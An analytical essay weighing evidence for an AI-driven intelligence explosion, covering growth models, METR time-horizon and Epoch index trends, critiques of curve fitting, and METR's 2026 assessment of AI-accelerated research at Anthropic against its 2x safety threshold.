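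In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI systems writing code internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but no public data show how large it is now.

In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

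### Computing power and experiments

An AI system can propose thousands of changes to its own training, but testing which of them work requires chips. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

Whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that it couldn't, according to Chan and colleagues. Larger experiments may be necessary because a change that helps a small model may be useless in a large one. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do so more reliably.

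Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can replace extra computing power, using changes in their relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. A randomised experiment that gave teams different amounts of each would be better but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, millions of AI researchers wouldn't help much either.

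Progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved more for large models than for small ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of two numbers, algorithm quality and training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 doesn't increase capability unless training compute also rises.

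Researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected more computing power every year. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that work with the chips they have.

AI might also speed up only the parts of research that are easiest to check. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed on that chip. A series of such improvements could look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stop. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar pattern, because adding agents and computing power to a problem leads to more waste and repetition.

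A shortage of computing power need not stop the loop entirely, because companies can buy more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in money to pay for more. But chips take time to manufacture, and data centres need electricity and permits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop that depends on more chips would therefore probably accelerate more slowly than one that needs only software.

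### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis lack enough support, and that its defenders have to supply the missing evidence. Besides diminishing returns and bottlenecks, he cites chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

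The chess example is weaker than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in a game, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one, so progress that is linear in ratings is exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much research a more capable model can do, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

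Thorstad also criticises Nick Bostrom, who models the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. Bostrom gives examples of easy gains, such as simplifying the first computer emulation of a human brain to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that the first gains might come quickly, but sees no reason why they should continue until the machine is vastly more intelligent than people.

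Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to such criticism in "Rebooting the Singularity". They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety but faces much less convincing objections. They also think the evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It calls the most extreme take-offs "highly improbable" but considers it credible that self-improvement could, in a short time, change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

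The two versions need very different amounts of evidence. With r at 1.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about six times as much cumulative research as before, and a thousandfold gain takes about 200 times as much. Someone who predicts the thousandfold gain has to show that r would stay above 1 for far longer. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, which is some evidence that large gains are possible. But people achieved this with rapidly growing staff and computing power, so it doesn't show that AI could do the same on a fixed stock of chips.

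I think Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a sustained explosion. But he goes too far in claiming that the falsity of this prediction should be uncontroversial, because estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. A confident prediction that automated research would soon fade also needs evidence. Defenders of the weak version should say in advance how large a speed-up they expect, because otherwise almost any speed-up could count as a success.

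AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. The most useful figures would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### How long each trip round the loop takes

Even an accurate value of r would leave out the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The formulas above assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can do any research.

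A finite-time singularity requires the time per generation to approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is then 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., which never exceeds 12 months. If the nth generation instead takes 6/n months, the times still approach zero, but the total grows without limit. The first hundred generations take about 31 months and the first million take about seven years, and only a finite number can finish by any given date.

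Capability can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if generation times fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. The size of each improvement then hardly matters, since even the same fixed gain in every generation is enough. If the sum is infinite, no finite gain per generation can make capability infinite in a finite time.

The doubling time can't replace this measure. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, and three successive generations are 2, 4 and 16 times as capable as the one before. The doubling time falls from three months to about six weeks and then to about three weeks. This makes a singularity look close, even though there are still only four generations a year.

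Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Suppose each round in the example with r at 1.3 requires training one new model for at least three months. The eighth round would be the first to reach this limit, when efficiency was already about 550 times its starting level. After that, efficiency could no longer become infinite in a finite time, although each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last.

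Progress can be fast even if there is a lower limit on how long each generation takes. If each generation took a month and raised capability by 30%, capability would grow about 23-fold in a year.

Some feedback loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but these rewrites will probably soon stop helping unless the model itself changes. Other loops are much longer, since new chipmaking machines can take decades to develop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times (how long each round of improvement takes), especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

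These reports would show whether a shrinking doubling time comes from more frequent generations or from larger gains in each one. A company with a three-month cycle would produce about eight readings in two years, so a trend could appear long before anything changed in the national accounts. Release dates are a poor substitute because companies often release models months after finishing them, or never release them.

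More chips can also shorten a training run, so companies would have to report their computing power. If the generation time fell from twelve months to six and then to three on the same chips, that would be strong evidence that AI was shortening its own development cycle. It wouldn't prove that the time would keep falling towards zero, since no finite record can. If the generation time stayed at three months for years while AI did nearly all the research, a finite-time singularity would look very unlikely.

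## Whether AI capabilities are improving at a rising rate

AI companies rarely publish how long each round of improvement takes, but outsiders can test the models they release. People who think AI progress is accelerating usually point to two public curves from these tests, METR's time horizon, which measures ability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Both curves became steeper around 2024, but it is much less clear that they have kept getting steeper since.

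### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

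Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

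Kwa and his co-authors found that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a sixth to a quarter as long as h. If the fraction is a fifth, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon would perform as follows:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

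The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the measured pace.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

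The reanalysis couldn't test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, they would have finished faster than a typical professional. The estimated time horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

### Three start dates, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The last column of the table extends each trend to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours). Each extension starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

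| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The trend measured from 2019 is roughly the one METR first reported, while the trend measured from 2024 shows annual growth nearly five times as large. Neither starting date is a mistake, but the faster trend is based on less than two years of models. METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but it gives no range for the trend since 2024.

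Changing the tasks affected the trend almost as much as changing the start date. METR's new set lowered the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to about a fifth. A cut of that size undoes about a third of one doubling, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

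The three trends all include the same recent models, so they can't show whether growth was still speeding up at the end of the record. Splitting the record into periods that don't overlap is a better way to test this.

| Period | Change in horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (February 2019 to March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (to May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 828 |
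| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (to February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (to November 2025) | 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes | 113 |

The horizon barely moved for over a year, then rose very fast, then a little more slowly. Growth looks especially steep in a trend that starts in 2024 because it begins at the end of the slow period. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 151 days.

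Comparisons between single models are noisy, so the increase in doubling time from 80 to 113 days doesn't establish a slowdown. METR's range for GPT-4o is 3 to 10 minutes. If the true figure was 10, the doubling time in the third row would be 111 days, almost the same as in the fourth. On these figures, growth was clearly faster after mid-2024 than before, but there is no sign of further acceleration in 2025.

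### Readings above 16 hours

To find a model's 50% point accurately, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

A small example shows how unstable the result becomes. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β were still 0.86, a model that solved 70% of them would have a horizon of about 21 hours. The horizon would be about 40 hours at 80% and about 100 hours at 90%. Ten percentage points is only about three tasks, so a few lucky runs or badly written tasks could double the horizon.

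METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since Claude Opus 4.5 about ten weeks earlier, and the high end would mean a doubling every three weeks. Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

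When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, follows this warning and leaves out models above that limit when it fits the trend. This is sensible, but it removes the most capable models, which would show any recent acceleration.

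METR replaced its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A steady growth rate would produce continued exponential improvement, though estimating how long people would need involves more guesswork for longer tasks.

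### Progress on real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs because they have clear instructions and answers a computer can score. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the worker to economise on a limited resource, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

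He makes a good case against reading "two hours" as two hours of anyone's job. Kwa and his co-authors found something similar when they tested real fixes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones, so messiness is a weaker objection to the growth rate than to the level of performance. It remains doubtful whether this also holds for work that needs judgement. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

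*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses OpenAI's records of its own work to report that the length of real research tasks AI could do there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models get better, which would keep the measured length down. Still, anyone who claims that all of AI's abilities are accelerating has to explain this result.

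### Epoch's index and the break in April 2024

Any benchmark has a ceiling. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and its score follows an S-curve starting at 50%. The scores might be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although ability is rising steadily. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think progress was ending.

Epoch's index avoids this problem by combining benchmarks. It uses item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together. If some AI models took both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their scores connect the two, and the scale can continue after the old benchmark has reached its ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation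 and validity of AI time horizons*, note as a drawback that an index point has no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's unit is human time.

Epoch reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In later Epoch data, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

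A break date found by searching the data has to meet a stricter standard than one named in advance. But METR's series, which uses different tasks, also steepens around mid-2024. The two series cover many of the same AI models, so they aren't fully independent, but it is unlikely that both breaks come from quirks of the tests.

### One step up or a rate that keeps rising

Progress on Epoch's index sped up once, from about 8 points a year to 15, and then stayed at that rate for more than two years. A self-reinforcing process should have kept raising the rate. If the rate had risen by another 90% over the following two years, the index would now be gaining nearly 30 points a year.

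The step has a plausible one-off cause. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a computer rewards correct answers. This works especially well for code and mathematics, which are well represented in the benchmarks. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very fast while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total budget.

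In its original paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is evidence against a singularity in those years, but the comparison was made too early to include most of the faster growth.

The public models of 2026 could reflect a second one-time jump in capabilities rather than a rising rate of improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November essay, accepts that released models alone could show one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that unreleased models rule out this reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

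With only a few data points, a rising rate looks like a series of steps, so two steps would be harder to dismiss than one. To see how long it would take to tell a rising rate from a constant one, suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes 120 days. In one case every later doubling also takes 120 days, and in the other each takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
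|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 130 hours | 170 hours |
| 2 years | 1,100 hours | 7,600 hours |

After one year the two cases differ by a factor of 1.3, which is far too little to detect when the range for a single model spans a factor of ten or more. After two years they differ by a factor of seven, but the task lengths are then 1,100 hours, which is more than six months of full-time work, and 7,600 hours, which is nearly four years. METR would have to measure how long people take on such tasks, and it could hardly pay many people to attempt them. The benchmark may therefore become unusable at about the time the two cases differ enough to tell apart.

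### The same progress on different scales

Chess ratings can rise steadily while the odds of winning grow exponentially, so whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on the measure used. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that general measures of AI have the same problem. Even if everyone agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, nobody would know how many times more intelligent it was.

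Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts measures of AI capability with temperature. One extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has such a unit. He therefore thinks that claims about "exponential" improvement or "big leaps" lack a proper foundation.

The same models' progress can look steady or explosive depending on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to Epoch's index. At that rate, a constant gain of 15 points a year appears as a straight line on the index but corresponds to a tenfold rise in efficiency every year.

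Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

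The best models passed through this flat region in 2024, but it probably explains little of their sudden progress. METR's method assumes there is no flat region, and when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points nearly matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of human time. The flat region is still a reason for caution about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours.

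Lewis is right that gentle curvature is weak evidence, because a different scale can remove it. A sudden break is more robust, because if progress becomes 90% faster all at once, it does so on every smooth scale. The same conversion applies just before and just after the break. This is another reason to trust the step in 2024 more than any claim that the rate is gradually rising.

Some scales can even produce a singularity from ordinary progress. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks it attempts per mistake is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This number follows the r = 2 hyperbola exactly, even though accuracy only rose linearly from 90% to 100%.

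Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity produced by the choice of measure. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake for each minute the work would take a human, its 50% horizon is about 69 minutes. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, and removing it makes the horizon infinite. Such an agent would be perfectly reliable at the benchmark's kinds of task, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea. Another system might solve far harder problems.

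An infinite time horizon wouldn't necessarily speed up AI research, because the horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, not how quickly it completes them.

### An exact date from one curve in five

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a deliberately absurd essay with a serious point, calculates a singularity in 2034 to the millisecond. The author collected five measures:

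- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes
- the number of papers on the preprint site arXiv about "emergent" AI behaviour, over the previous twelve months

He then fitted a hyperbola to each:

y = k / (date of singularity − t) + c

When he fitted a hyperbola to all five measures together, the best-fitting date for the singularity was always the latest one he allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line. He therefore looked for measures that had a best date of their own, and found only one, the count of papers. A straight line fitted the other four better. One of those four, Copilot's share of code, had just two data points, which a curve with two free constants fits perfectly whatever the date.

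The singularity date comes entirely from how often researchers write about emergence, so it didn't change when the author corrected three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found. The analysis is a joke, and its author concludes that people's excitement is accelerating while the machines improve steadily.

Even the claim about excitement goes too far. The essay compares the hyperbola with a straight line, but the important comparison is with an exponential. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in 2020, 200 in 2022 and 400 in 2024, which is steady doubling every two years. The hyperbola

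papers = 2,400 / (2028 − year) − 200

passes exactly through all three points, so the method would announce a singularity in 2028. If the field keeps doubling and publishes 800 papers in 2026, a new fit to the latest three points gives 2030. The date moves back by two years every two years, and the singularity never comes.

The precision is also misleading, because a computer can calculate a best-fitting date to the millisecond from any data, including data with no singularity in them. Each twelve-month total shares most of its papers with the totals just before and after it, so the series contains much less independent information than its number of points suggests. The essay's margin of error also doesn't account for the author trying five measures and keeping the one that gave a date.

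## The 2026 examination of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

Public tests cover only the models that companies release, while the companies' researchers already work with newer ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. No earlier test examined as directly I. J. Good's claim that machines will speed up the development of better machines. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of the conclusion.

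### Access to the records, but not to the models

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

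Anthropic supplied METR with benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, records of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the interviews left out some sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld a few items. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models, mostly for data analysis.

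*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for the models that matter most to the result.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and kept the right to tell readers where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

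His reason is plausible, but the public still has little more than METR's judgement and one curve of benchmark scores. Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

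METR's overall judgement also takes the redacted evidence into account. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

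They saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But they said they were not confident in this conclusion, and they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because sceptics didn't expect it, a doubling of the pace, if real, is informative evidence.

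### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

The estimate relies heavily on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. METR placed each model on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

The technical document that came with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The difference therefore doesn't show that the pace increased again within a few weeks. Both figures are also well inside METR's interval, so they are consistent.

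That interval is too narrow. Brinsa notes that it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's scores began rising faster or simply jumped once. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. On the original graph, the scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A single jump of 14 points, followed by growth at the old rate, would also add 29 points in the first year. Claude Mythos, which is larger than its predecessors, could have caused such a jump.

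METR's unreleased models kept scoring higher after Mythos, which is evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller speed-up, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. Growth would then be about 25 points a year instead of 29, a difference that is hard to detect with so few models. This is an informal analysis of a published picture, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of line.

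The redrawn graph also affects estimates of generation times. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, so dprkay suspects they are different versions of the same underlying systems. If so, three model names in four months don't mean that Anthropic went through three rounds of self-improvement.

### Was Anthropic just catching up?

METR lists as a limitation that its estimate would exaggerate the acceleration if the comparison period was unusually slow. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

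A more specific rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that began in 2024 and discussed METR's findings in November 2026. The best score on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a speedup of about the same size, but in late 2025 rather than 2024. Anthropic may have gotten the same one-time benefit a year later than OpenAI.

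Evidence from OpenAI supports this explanation. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so the pace can double without AI doing much of the research. And if coding agents doubled Anthropic's pace in 2026, they should have sped up OpenAI too, since its researchers also use them heavily. OpenAI's models should then show a second break, but none is visible in the public scores.

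OpenAI's unreleased models might show a break, but this is a rather weak reply because Anthropic's break is already visible in its public models. A better reply is that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. On this account, new training methods started the acceleration, and AI assistance kept it going when the effect of those methods would otherwise have faded.

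The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should fade once that training takes up a large part of the budget, and Anthropic's rate should fall back towards 15 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should stay high or rise. In that case the industry's best score should also rise faster, since Anthropic's models now set it, in nostalgebraist's view.

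### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's figure of 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is an AI safety researcher at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

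METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that goes into training. But companies also use chips to test ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × C^0.45

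L is research labour, including the work of AI systems, and C is the computing power for research. If AI makes labour four times as productive and Anthropic also provides four times as much computing power, software progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra computing power, it becomes only 2.1 times as fast.

When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise found that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

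Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Also, if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase was part of the feedback loop, and it is reasonable to credit AI with the result.

This distinction matters for testing the singularity hypothesis, however, because a loop that depends on buying more chips can't speed up as suddenly as one that needs only better software. METR's published findings don't show which kind of loop Anthropic has.

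### Would researchers have to be ten times as fast?

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies that AI makes researchers far more than twice as productive. If training compute and software each contributed half of the old pace, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. She estimates that software progress has become two to three times as fast.

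Software progress also needs experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that ten times as much labour is needed.

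This figure depends heavily on how much computing power went to experiments. If that computing power rose above trend by the same factor as labour, as Tadepalli suspects, then labour only had to become two to three times as productive at the start. An outsider who accepts METR's doubling could therefore reasonably believe that AI makes an Anthropic researcher either three or ten times as productive.

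Cotra points out that ten is close to Anthropic employees' own estimate. In October they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

The agreement means little because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Also, when one person works faster, the company doesn't necessarily progress faster. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day still has to wait for chips, and may produce nothing useful.

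In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

A randomised trial would be better evidence, but trials have become difficult to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers declined to join a second trial, which began in August 2025, because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate how much AI speeds programmers up.

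In one of METR's interviews at Anthropic, a researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This is a believable way for AI to speed up research, though the account doesn't include an estimate of the speedup.

### The 2x threshold

Anthropic named its own test in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

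- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The table shows the acceleration under several assumptions. The range for AI's part comes from applying the stated share to both ends of METR's interval, which treats the share as certain.

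| What counts | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AI's part, if its share is 80% | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| AI's part, if its share is 44% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| All causes, every developer's models | 1.4 | – |

If only the part due to AI counts, METR's figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. This is below the threshold of 2, but the range includes 2. Cotra's summary doesn't require subtracting the other causes, as long as AI plausibly explains the doubling. The relevant figure is then 1.9, and she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

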